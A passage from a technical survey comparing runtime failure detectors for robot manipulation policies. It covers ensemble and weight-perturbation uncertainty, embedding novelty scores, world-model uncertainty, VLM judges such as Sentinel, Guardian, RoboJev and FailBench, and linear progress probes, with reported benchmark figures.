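The first term is the average spread within a model, and the second is the disagreement between the models' mean actions. All the variance is in the first term if every model sends the robot left half the time and right half the time, and in the second if half the models always send it left and the others always send it right.

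ACE and token entropy use one model, so they mainly measure the first term. They can still rise in unfamiliar scenes, because a model's samples often scatter there, but Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) argue in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that this link is indirect. A single model's entropy can't show whether another equally well-trained model would have acted differently. Denoising acceleration reflects both kinds of uncertainty, since paths bend at harmless decision points as well as in unfamiliar scenes. The Diff-DAgger loss is harder to classify. It is designed to respond to missing data and largely ignores harmless choices, but it also relies on one network, which evaluates its own output.

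### Disagreement between models

A small ensemble can measure the second term directly. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tune the same base model twice, with the data in a different order each time. Both models start from the same noise. Model i follows its own path towards an action, and at each point x_s on that path the detector compares its velocity with model j's. The velocity-field disagreement (VFD) is

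VFD = average over model pairs, starting noise and denoising steps of [s / (1 − s)] · ‖v_i(x_s, o) − v_j(x_s, o)‖²

The weight s / (1 − s) comes from a theorem in the paper, which states that for ideal velocity fields, the weighted disagreement along the whole path equals the KL divergence between the two models' action distributions. Late disagreements dominate because the weight increases with s. With ten denoising steps, it rises from 0.11 at s = 0.1 to 9 at s = 0.9.

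In simulation, VFD reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus and 0.64 on Push-T, where ACE reached 0.55. VFD at the start of a task also tended to be higher on tasks that the policy failed more often. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, its rank correlation with the failure rate ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 across three policies, compared with −0.29 to 0.31 for ACE.

Keller and colleagues found that tests of this kind on LIBERO's long tasks mostly measure how well a score identifies which tasks the training demonstrations cover. Chance variation between attempts makes it hard to tell whether the score also ranks situations correctly within one task. That within-task ranking matters more for a detector on a robot that repeats the same job.

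Members of an ensemble may also disagree about harmless choices. VFD would be high for two policies that had learned to push in opposite directions, like those in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, even though both are correct. Fine-tuning the members from a shared base may make such disagreement less likely.

The ensemble requires a second fine-tuned model. The standard two-model version added 89 ms per plan, and a reduced version with one starting noise and one comparison point added 32 ms.

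### Perturbing the weights of one model

Adding small random changes to one model's weights avoids training a second model. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, change selected weight matrices in the vision-language part of π0.5:

W′ = W + (σ / √d_in) · A Bᵀ

A and B are random matrices with 64 columns each, d_in is the width of the layer's input, and σ controls the strength of the weight changes. The robot executes the unmodified model's action, while four copies with altered weights plan from the same observation and starting noise. Each copy keeps its random changes for the whole rollout and requires another run of the VLA. The score is the variance across the five plans, averaged over time steps and coordinates. Because the noise is identical, any difference between the plans comes from the weights.

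Lee and Har tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects, changes the surroundings or alters the objects' appearance. Over 12 sets of tasks and 6,000 rollouts, weight perturbation had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the variance of five samples from the unmodified model. It scored higher on all 12 sets, which is fairly strong evidence that changing the weights adds information beyond what changing the noise provides.

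The comparison with ACE is closer. ACE averaged 0.843 with only five samples and was ahead on 6 of the 12 sets, but weight perturbation had the higher average balanced accuracy, 0.760 against 0.706.

The method needs no training, but Lee and Har chose σ using labelled successes and failures. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, so a team with only successful runs would have little basis for choosing σ.

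### Distance from the demonstrations

Keller and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty without comparing actions at all. They add a small calculation to an already trained policy, which is why they call the method post-hoc. It takes the policy's embedding z of the current observation and measures how well the embeddings Z of the training demonstrations cover it:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z), with k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

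The similarity k is the same kind as in MMD, and ℓ sets how quickly it falls with distance. K contains the similarities between the demonstrations, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. With a single demonstration and a negligible λ, the formula becomes u = 1 − k². An observation identical to the demonstration scores 0, one with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.75, and a very different one scores close to 1.

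The setup takes one pass over the demonstrations and one matrix factorisation. In tests with SmolVLA, a small flow-based VLA, on LIBERO's long tasks, the scores were about as good as a two-model ensemble's for ranking tasks by success and selecting new demonstrations to collect. Scoring was up to about 50 times faster. These tests concern decisions made before the robot starts, so they don't establish how well the score would work as an alarm during a rollout.

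| Score | Extra computation per plan | Kind of uncertainty | Uses labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 29 to 255 more chunks in Römer and colleagues' tests, 4 in Lee and Har's | Mainly varied demonstrations | No |
| Diff-DAgger loss | One batch of 512 denoising evaluations | Intended for missing data | No |
| Windowed token entropy | None | Mainly varied demonstrations | For tuning |
| Denoising acceleration | None | Both, mixed | No |
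| VFD | A second model, 32 to 89 ms | Missing data | No |
| Weight perturbation | Four more runs of the VLA | Missing data | To choose σ |
| Distance from demonstrations | None, or nine extra denoising steps, depending on the version | Missing data | No |

### Confident mistakes

Rao and colleagues describe a simulated rollout in which the policy was told to turn off a burner but turned on a different one. Denoising acceleration stayed low throughout. They trace the error to the vision-language part of the model, which misread the instruction before the action head generated any motion. Given that misreading, the action was unambiguous, so resampling would probably have produced it again. ACE would then find a single cluster, and the Diff-DAgger loss would be low if the motion was typical of the training data. In a token-based policy, the wrong token would have a high probability.

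Comparing models can expose some confident mistakes. In one of Lee and Har's examples, the policy picked up a bowl and carried it to the plate's position during training, although the plate had moved. Weight perturbation raised an alarm before the failure, presumably because the altered copies didn't all reproduce the memorised motion. But on another set of tasks with moved objects, where the policy failed 79% of the time, weight perturbation's AUROC was only 0.640, and ACE's was 0.428, worse than chance.

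If every model in an ensemble learns the same mistake from the same data, their predictions agree and the uncertainty score stays low. Distance from the demonstrations doesn't reveal the mistake either when the scene and instruction are both familiar, because it depends on what the policy observes and not on whether its action is right.

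## Measuring how unfamiliar the scene is to the policy

A novelty score measures how much the robot's current observation differs from familiar ones, which come from the demonstrations or from successful rollouts. Comparing raw camera images would work badly, because a slight change in lighting alters every pixel while a dropped screw alters only a few. Novelty scores therefore compare embeddings, usually the ones the policy computes while producing an action. Keller and colleagues use one such score, the distance from the demonstrations.

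A scene can be unfamiliar from the start, for example because someone moved the camera or swapped an object. It can also become unfamiliar when the policy makes a mistake, such as dropping a cube on the floor, which doesn't happen in successful runs. A novelty score can therefore detect failures even when the scene starts out familiar, and it doesn't require any examples of failure.

### Distance to familiar embeddings

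The simplest approach is to store the familiar embeddings and measure the distance from a new one to its nearest neighbours. Grouping the stored embeddings into clusters makes this faster. A common version, PCA-kmeans, first compresses the embeddings to the directions in which the familiar ones vary most. It then sorts them into clusters and scores a new embedding z by its distance to the nearest cluster centre μ_c:

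s(z) = min over c of ‖z − μ_c‖

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used 64 clusters.

This distance treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the familiar embeddings vary in each direction:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the familiar embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

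Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula then becomes d² = (x² + y² − 1.6xy) / 0.36.

| Embedding | Straight-line distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 6.32 |

Both points are equally far from the mean, but the second breaks the usual pattern and scores three times as high.

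The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the familiar embeddings form a single cloud. Suppose one coordinate is near −3 when the gripper is open and near +3 when closed, with a standard deviation of 1 around each value. If the gripper is open half the time, the overall mean is 0 and the variance is 10. A value of 0, which hardly ever occurs, gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while the two typical values get 0.95. Distance to the nearest cluster center ranks them correctly, giving 3 for the rare value and 0 for the typical ones.

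Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. For an embedding with 512 coordinates, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, far more than ten short rollouts can determine. Even so, Agia and colleagues found the Mahalanobis distance more stable than distances to the nearest 1, 5 or 10 embeddings. When they scored a calibration rollout, they removed its own embeddings from the familiar set, because otherwise the calibration scores and the threshold would have been too low.

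### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the explicit distance with two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor network f learns to reproduce the target's outputs on familiar data. In the version that Römer and colleagues use, both networks receive the embedding h(o) from the policy's own encoder, and the score is the distance between their outputs:

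s(o) = ‖f(h(o)) − g(h(o))‖

The predictor learns to match the target's arbitrary outputs only where it has training data, so a large gap between the two suggests an unfamiliar input.

As a toy example, let the embedding be a single number x, let the target compute |x|, and let all familiar values be positive. The predictor can fit them by learning f(x) = x. The gap is then 0 at x = 2 and 4 at x = −2. But if no familiar value exceeds 3, x = 50 is also unfamiliar, and the gap there is 0. RND detects unfamiliar inputs only where the predictor extrapolates badly, which is not guaranteed. In practice the networks have many outputs, so an accidental match on all of them is unlikely.

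Römer and colleagues gave the target four layers and the predictor six, so that the predictor has enough capacity to match the target on familiar data. Because the policy's encoder has already interpreted the images, 50 successful rollouts in simulation, or 10 on a physical robot, were enough to train the predictor. They also expect anomalies in the embedding to be more informative about failure than anomalies in the raw images.

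### Carrying an observation back to noise

Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, uses flow matching with embeddings in place of actions. A network learns velocities that carry random noise to familiar embeddings, and the detector follows them backwards, from the current embedding to a noise vector z₀. The score is the squared length of that vector:

s(o) = ‖z₀‖²

The noise used in training follows a standard Gaussian distribution, whose log-probability is −‖z₀‖² / 2 plus a constant, so longer vectors are less probable. Familiar embeddings map back to typical noise, while unfamiliar ones should map to vectors that are improbable under this distribution.

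If the familiar embeddings were single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, an ideal flow would map x to (x − 10) / 2. An embedding of 11 would score 0.25 and one of 18 would score 16. These scores equal the squared Mahalanobis distances, and the same holds in any number of dimensions when the familiar embeddings form one Gaussian cloud. The extra training helps only if the familiar embeddings form several clusters or a curved shape, which a flow can learn but a covariance matrix can't describe.

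The logpZO score leaves out how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the embedding, so it is not quite the embedding's probability.

### Learned and post-hoc scores in simulation

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a framework that can combine any score with a threshold fitted to successful rollouts. They used it to compare six learned scores, which require training an additional network, with three post-hoc scores, which don't. The post-hoc scores were PCA-kmeans, STAC (the comparison of successive batches of plans), and a measure of how smoothly the robot moves.

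The simulated tests ran four manipulation tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, each in normal conditions and with a camera that jumped 10 cm upwards during the rollout. These eight settings gave 16 comparisons on two accuracy measures, one of them balanced accuracy, and 8 on detection time. The table shows results for a flow-matching policy. The counts of first places include ties.

| Score | Kind | Most accurate, of 16 | Among the three most accurate, of 16 | Among the three fastest, of 8 |
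|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Learned | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| RND | Learned | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| STAC | Post-hoc | 3 | 6 | Slowest in nearly all |
| PCA-kmeans | Post-hoc | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The learned scores ranked higher, but it is hard to tell from rankings how large their lead was. There were also twice as many learned scores, which gave that group more chances to come first. STAC was at a further disadvantage because its threshold was constant, while the others' thresholds varied over the rollout. Even the best FAIL-Detect score in each setting, chosen after the results were known, averaged only about 75% accuracy.

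In the rollouts Xu and colleagues examined, logpZO often jumped at a recognisable moment, such as when a part slipped out of the gripper or the robot dropped a hammer while passing it between its arms. But they found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a detector could miss a change in the scene that leaves the gripper's position normal.

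Computing logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 samples.

Römer and colleagues found a smaller gap on five other tasks. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.61 for PCA-kmeans, 0.67 for RND and 0.69 for logpZO, and PCA-kmeans beat every other method on one task. A team that wants to avoid training another network therefore has reason to try a simple distance measure first.

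### Reading the last layer of a VLA

VLA-FAIL, the detector by Seligmann and colleagues, uses a distance score called the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD). LLMD uses the features just before the VLA's final layer, where the network has one feature vector, or token, for each action in the chunk.

In a flow-based VLA, these features depend on the partly denoised action as well as the observation, so the same camera image can produce different features each time. LLMD removes this variation by running the network once per observation, always from the same noise vector. It reads the features at the start of denoising because pure noise is a plausible input for any scene, whereas a partly denoised action that suits one scene may be implausible in another.

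One pass over the fine-tuning data then gives a mean μ_s and a covariance matrix Σ_s for each position s in the chunk. With f_s as the current feature vector at that position, the score is

LLMD = max over s of (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ (Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s)

where λ is a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible. If three positions score 20, 22 and 90, LLMD is 90, so a single strange token can raise an alarm. Using separate statistics for each position worked better than pooling them on all the physical tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that a network may need different features to plan further ahead.

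In their tests, the choice of features mattered more than the choice of distance. On physical tasks, RND and logpZO performed about as well as LLMD on average with the same last-layer features, but took more than twice as long to prepare. With π0.5, replacing the fixed noise with random noise and reading features from all denoising steps cut RND's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.73 to 0.49.

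VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either LLMD or action chunk consistency (ACC), which compares overlapping plans, crosses its threshold. The table gives average results on LIBERO-Plus, the simulated benchmark of perturbed tasks. The delay measure is the area under a curve of detection time against precision, and lower values are better. A missed failure counts as detected at the time limit.

| Score | X-VLA: precision–recall area | X-VLA: delay | π0.5: precision–recall area | π0.5: delay |
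|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| LLMD | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Either (VLA-FAIL) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| ACE, from 32 sampled plans | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

With X-VLA, the combination is nearly as accurate as ACC and has a lower delay than either component. With π0.5, ACC alone did slightly better on both measures, although the differences are well within the margin of error. So in simulation, only the X-VLA results support adding LLMD. LLMD may help less with π0.5 because that policy copes better with changed scenes, as it did in Ide and colleagues' tests with shifted objects, which would make novelty a weaker sign that it will fail.

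The two scores detect different failures. LLMD tended to be better at detecting endless retries and rollouts in which the policy fell back on a default motion that didn't fit the scene. It missed failures in which the features stayed close to those in the training data. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which a team using someone else's model may not have.

### The uncertainty of a world model

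The novelty scores so far use only one moment at a time, so they may miss changes that show only in how things move. For example, a block with half its usual friction looks normal in a still image.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) measure novelty with a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from recent images, robot positions and actions. They train it only on normal runs. A pretrained NVIDIA network first compresses the images. For each number z in the next compressed image, the world model then predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The novelty score is the average of these standard deviations.

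The part of the training objective that teaches the model its uncertainty is, up to a constant,

log σ + (z − μ)² / (2σ²)

The loss is smallest when σ matches the typical prediction error. If the model is usually off by 0.1, a σ of 0.1 is best. The model therefore learns a low σ where normal runs are easy to predict. The loss does not force σ to rise in situations absent from training, so whether it does has to be tested.

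In PushT, Ward and colleagues trained the model on 1,028 normal rollouts of a diffusion policy, then coloured the T-shaped block orange or green, halved its friction, or removed its friction. Uncertainty was generally higher in the changed rollouts than in normal ones, even when only the friction differed.

However, Ward and colleagues introduced these changes to force failures and counted every changed rollout as a failure. The test therefore shows that the model detects a changed block, but not whether it can tell a failure from a success when the block has changed. They acknowledge that a harmless change, such as a new background colour, may cause a false alarm.

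They also tried using the prediction error as the score, which is available only after the next observation arrives. On recordings of a physical two-armed robot handling cables, it was less accurate than the uncertainty, perhaps because a prediction can be right by chance. In one recording, the uncertainty also rose during grasps that the operator abandoned, although these weren't failures. Ward and colleagues point out that grasp attempts make up only a small part of the normal data, so the uncertainty evidently responds to anything rare, whether or not it is a failure.

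### Successes in unfamiliar scenes

The main objection to novelty scores is that a policy may succeed in an unfamiliar scene, as it did in 41% of the box-closing rollouts with unfamiliar boxes. For that task, Agia and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance in embeddings from the policy's own encoder and from two general-purpose image networks, CLIP and ResNet.

| Embedding | Familiar boxes: detection / false-alarm rate | Unfamiliar boxes: detection / false-alarm rate | Average detection time, unfamiliar boxes |
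|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's encoder | 25% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet | 100% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 15.5 s |

CLIP and ResNet worked very well with familiar boxes, presumably because a failed attempt leaves the scene looking different from a successful one. With unfamiliar boxes, all three raised an alarm in every rollout, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The overall accuracy across both sets of boxes is 0.78 or 0.79, which hides this failure.

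With the policy's encoder, the alarm went off after an average of 1.6 seconds, in rollouts that could last 24 seconds. Few failures could have started by then, so the score was almost certainly responding to the box rather than to the robot's actions. Adding up scores over the rollout probably made this worse, because a box that looks slightly odd at every step soon pushes the total above that of any normal run, even when the task is going well.

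Agia and colleagues call such scores not policy-aware, because they don't account for how the policy behaves in the unfamiliar state. Using the policy's own encoder evidently doesn't solve this, because an encoder can register a difference in size that the rest of the policy handles without trouble.

But unfamiliar states sometimes do coincide with failure. Embedding distance performed strongly in PushT, where Agia and colleagues also tested unfamiliar shapes and sizes. They concluded that unfamiliar states happened to be correlated with failure in that task. A team can't know in advance whether its task will resemble PushT or the box, so it needs to test the detector on successes in unfamiliar conditions.

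Xu and colleagues partly defend these false alarms. On physical robots, they found that successes in unfamiliar conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggested that some should perhaps count as failures. This is reasonable if the quality of the motion matters, as it does around people or fragile objects, but less convincing for a robot that only has to close a box. It also makes the detector's results depend on a stricter definition of success than the task's original one.

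### Requiring two signals at once

FIPER, the full detector by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when both the RND score and the entropy of the sampled action chunks (ACE) exceed their thresholds. Neither an unfamiliar scene nor brief indecision by the policy is enough on its own to trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues expect real failures to show both signs.

They first checked whether each score ranked failures in familiar conditions above successes in unfamiliar ones. Both did on average, and the gap was larger for RND than for PCA-kmeans or logpZO. They then compared whole detectors on five tasks, using 300 to 800 test rollouts for each simulated task and 20 for each physical one. The table shows balanced accuracy.

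| Task | RND alone | ACE alone | Both (FIPER) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 (logpZO) |
| Stacking blocks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 (PCA-kmeans) |
| PushT | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 (STAC) |
| Folding a rope (physical) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.67 (STAC) |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.92 (logpZO) |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 (logpZO) |

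FIPER has the best average, but a single score matched or beat it on all three simulated tasks. Four fifths of the improvement in the average over ACE alone comes from the chair task, which has 20 test rollouts. The evidence that adding the RND score improves on ACE is therefore weak. The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only elapsed time, so elapsed time may explain part of any detector's accuracy.

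FIPER raised its alarms after an average of 30% of the time limit, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. Its two components were faster on their own, at 18% for RND and 25% for ACE, because FIPER has to wait for the slower of the two. In the rope task, ACE alone raised its alarms at 13% of the time limit and FIPER at 33%, so ACE had better timestep-wise accuracy, 0.75 against 0.68, despite being slightly less accurate overall.

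Requiring both signals reduces false alarms. FIPER, which requires both, detected 91% of failures and raised an alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. With the same type of threshold, a version that needed only one of the two signals detected every failure but raised an alarm in 95% of successful rollouts. FIPER only partly answers the objection because it still raises many false alarms.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores do, while VLA-FAIL needs only one, and neither rule is better in general. Suppose two scores each detect 80% of failures and raise alarms in 20% of successes, and their errors are independent. Requiring both detects 64% of failures and raises false alarms in 4% of successes. Accepting either raises those rates to 96% and 36%. The balanced accuracy is 0.80 in both cases, the same as for one score alone. Requiring both makes sense when each score already detects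 nearly all failures but raises too many false alarms, as in FIPER. Accepting either makes sense when each score raises fairly few alarms and they miss different failures, as Seligmann and colleagues found on their physical tasks.

FIPER raises an alarm only when the RND score and ACE are both high. It therefore misses confident mistakes in unfamiliar scenes, such as a strange kitchen, because ACE stays low even when the RND score is high.

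## Judging whether the task is progressing

To catch a confident mistake in a familiar scene, a detector has to compare the scene with the instruction. One way is to have a VLM judge from video of the robot whether the task is on course. Reading an estimate of progress from the policy's own network takes much less computation.

### The frames, the prompt and the verdict

In Sentinel, Agia and colleagues run a VLM judge alongside STAC, their consistency score. The judge receives about one camera frame per second, from the start of the rollout to the present. Its prompt tells it that it is monitoring a household robot, describes the task in detail, and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. For the box-closing task, the description specifies which lids the robots should fold first and that they should push the lids rather than grasp them.

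The judge needs the times because a slow robot halfway through a task looks much like a stalled one. Closing one lid of a box is enough progress after 8 of the 24 seconds but not after 23. Its prompt therefore includes an instruction to return a failure verdict only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time.

In its reply, the model lists questions about how the robot and the objects moved, answers them from the frames, weighs the progress against the remaining time, and ends with "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues found that the model described the video more accurately when it generated its own questions than when the researchers supplied them. In *Guardian* (2025), Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues used this scheme with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge finished steps of real tasks. The scheme left accuracy about the same on two test sets and lowered it from 0.79 to 0.66 on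 a third.

The verdict is a word rather than a score, so there is no threshold to calibrate. Agia and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms only for STAC.

### Sentinel's judge in simulation

Agia and colleagues tested three VLMs in 2024, querying each one twice per rollout. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates.

| Model and input | Box, mostly erratic failures | Box, mostly progress failures | Cloth, progress failures |
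|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single image | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% |
| GPT-4o, video | 77% / 9% | 88% / 11% | 100% / 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, video | 100% / 45% | 98% / 43% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, video | 55% / 65% | 81% / 69% | 79% / 16% |

From a single image, without the opening frames, GPT-4o couldn't identify the lids or tell whether they had moved, so it returned "failure" for every box once the time had run out. Video fixed this for the box, but for the cloth only Claude gave usable verdicts. Agia and colleagues improved Claude's verdicts by taking a majority vote over three prompts; one included a video of a success, and another included images of the finished task. The vote detected 85% of failures with 7% false alarms.

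Sentinel used the better model for each task, GPT-4o for the box and Claude for the cloth. The model needs no training, but a team choosing one this way would need labelled rollouts of its own task, including failures.

Sentinel raises an alarm if either the judge or STAC does. Across the two tests with progress failures, its detection rate was 93%, compared with 44% for STAC alone, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. In the test with mostly erratic failures, STAC alone detected nearly all of them, so adding the judge mainly doubled the false-alarm rate to 13% and lowered overall accuracy to 0.91.

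The judge also raised its alarms late. In the box-closing task, they came on average about 21 seconds into rollouts limited to 24 seconds. The reported averages suggest that most came from the second query, less than a second before the limit. GPT-4o took another 14 seconds on average to reply. The alarm times appear to exclude this delay, since Agia and colleagues ran their detectors on recorded rollouts. On a live robot, most of these alarms would have arrived after the attempt was over.

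### Finished attempts and attempts in progress

Judging whether a finished attempt succeeded is a different problem from judging whether an ongoing one will succeed. When the task is to close a box, a box that is still open at the time limit is a failure, but an open box is normal before then. Most tests of VLM judges use finished attempts, and a judge built for those can be unsuitable for detecting failure during an attempt.

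Chen (2026) trained RoboJev, an open VLM, to output the probability that the robot has completed the task by the last frame. The training examples of failure include successful videos that Chen cut short. RoboJev should therefore give a low probability of success halfway through a good rollout, and a detector that treated a low probability as a warning would raise a false alarm.

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared progress and success estimates on 600 simulated rollouts. They used Robometer, a VLM trained on robot videos, which has a separate output for each. The success output is intended mainly for the end of an attempt. As a running alarm, the progress output had an AUROC of 0.78, while the success output had 0.51, about chance. Fine-tuning on successes and failures from the same tasks raised the progress output's AUROC to 0.92 but left the success output's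 at 0.51. This is probably because every rollout starts unfinished, so both successful and failed rollouts get low success estimates early on. A detector that keeps each rollout's worst score then can't tell them apart.

Tests on finished attempts still help assess a judge for runtime use, because a judge that can't detect a failure afterwards is unlikely to detect it halfway through.

### FailBench and the limits of a video

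*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest such test. It contains 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which recorded real robots. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier benchmarks relied on staged or edited ones. Thirteen detectors classified each attempt as a success or failure from the instruction and the recording.

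The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. GPT-4o reached 0.69. Stronger general models have appeared since, but the few results for them don't suggest a large improvement. On 459 clips from various laboratories and robots, Chen measured 77.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol, although each was given only four frames per clip.

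Scores varied widely by source. The best detector reached 0.95 on one set of staged failures, but none exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues think judges do well when they can tell the outcome from which object moved, and badly when the outcome depends on physical contact. Their explanation fits the assembly scores, but they based it on an informal inspection of a small share of the errors. They mention other possible reasons for the low assembly scores, including the small parts and the specialised knowledge the task board requires.

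Part of the problem is that the decisive detail may fill only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini, which wasn't told the outcome, pick out the relevant region from four frames and then judge a video cropped to that region. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and balanced accuracy on assembly rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. A higher-resolution view of the workspace therefore seems worth trying, but it won't settle questions about contact. Force or sound recordings might help settle them, and four of the sources include such recordings, but FailBench doesn't use them.

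When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to declare success. In one clip, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera but were clearly still on the table from two others, and the judge still declared success. The written reasoning behind this finding comes only from Gemma-4-31B, but Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar bias, detecting only 40% of 30 scripted failures. This bias is more dangerous in a failure detector than the opposite one, because it causes missed failures rather than false alarms.

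Other judges err toward reporting failure. GPT-4o did so in Sentinel's cloth task, and two of FailBench's specialised detectors answered "failure" to almost everything, so a builder can't assume which way a given judge will lean.

Navasardyan and colleagues also found that Gemma's reasoning was longer when its verdict was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 when it was right. They take this as evidence that more reasoning wouldn't remove the bias. That doesn't quite follow, since difficult clips could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

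### Guardian and training on manufactured failures

FailBench gives little evidence that training general-purpose VLMs on more robot failures improves failure detection, even though their original training data contains few. All five specialised detectors it tested scored below the general models they were fine-tuned from, three by 0.04 to 0.09 and two by so little that they effectively tied.

Guardian is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model by Pacaud and colleagues, who created its failure examples from successful runs. In simulation, they altered a step of the motion, for example by leaving the gripper open, missing the object slightly or moving the wrong object. For real recordings, they left the motion unchanged and either rewrote the instruction so that it no longer matched, or replaced the final image with the first one to imitate a lack of progress. The resulting dataset has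 about 36,000 examples and covers both faulty plans and faulty execution.

Guardian compares images from before and after a single step of the task. On three sets of real images not used in training, its accuracy in judging execution was 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for GPT-4o. In FailBench, it averaged only 0.63.

Most of this gap comes from differences between the test sets. Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85, close to its published results, on the two FailBench sets that Pacaud and colleagues built themselves. Both sets use before-and-after images, the format Guardian was trained on, and the failures in one come from the same procedure as its training data. Without these two sets, Guardian averages 0.60 and the untuned model 0.64. Guardian's training evidently doesn't carry over well to longer videos and other kinds of failure.

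Guardian can be useful within its own format. Pacaud and colleagues attached it to a modular policy on a physical arm, where it checked the plan and each step and could trigger up to three retries. The table gives successes across three tasks.

| Verifier | Normal conditions | A person moves or swaps objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Untuned VLM | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

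The untuned VLM made the robot succeed less often in normal conditions, because it often mistook successful steps for failures. Guardian judged steps more accurately. Across four test sets, it accepted 91% of successful steps and detected 76% of failed ones. It was weakest at detecting failures where the robot moved the right object to the wrong place or left it in the wrong state, catching 61% of them. A human review attributed 68% to 93% of its errors on real images to a wrong description of the images rather than to faulty reasoning from a correct one.

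### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

RoboJev looks much stronger at first, with a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. Chen trained it on 52,598 episodes. It takes ten frames of the attempt plus the final image from any other cameras. The table compares its balanced accuracy with that of two other models. One is the same VLM before robot training, which received identical images, and the other is GPT-6 Astra, which received four frames.

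| Test set | RoboJev | Before robot training | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, all 268 attempts | 95.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| SO-101, the 80 attempts at tasks absent from the robot training | 92.5% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots, 459 attempts | 78.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% |

The SO-101 test attempts come from the same source as 1,388 of the training episodes. They were recorded in separate sessions but in the same surroundings, and most of the tasks were the same. The tuned model loses most of its advantage over the untuned model on the two new tasks, and all of it on unfamiliar robots.

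The clips in the last row must be harder to judge as well as unfamiliar, since the two models without this robot training also score 9 and 16 points lower on them. RoboJev's probabilities also tend to be too low on these clips, so the fixed threshold of 0.5 is probably not the best one. Chen suggests setting the threshold with labelled clips from the new site.

Some attempts can't be judged from video. Of 200 public clips that a person labelled for another test, 65 were too unclear to call a success or a failure. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135, but on a working robot it would also encounter unclear cases.

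Speed is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds per verdict on a data-centre GPU. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds when it writes out its reasoning, and a version that gives only the answer takes 0.68 seconds and is slightly less accurate.

### Reading progress from the policy's activations

A VLA already processes the images and the instruction, so its activations, the numbers passing through its layers, may contain an estimate of how far along the task is. Bhardwaj and colleagues read it out with a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the activations z:

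r̂ = wᵀz + b

They fitted the weights on successful demonstrations alone. The label for each moment is the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, where T is the length of that demonstration. It falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and nobody has to annotate anything. With μ as the average length of a success, the alarm score is the amount by which the robot lags behind schedule:

s_t = r̂_t − (1 − t/μ)

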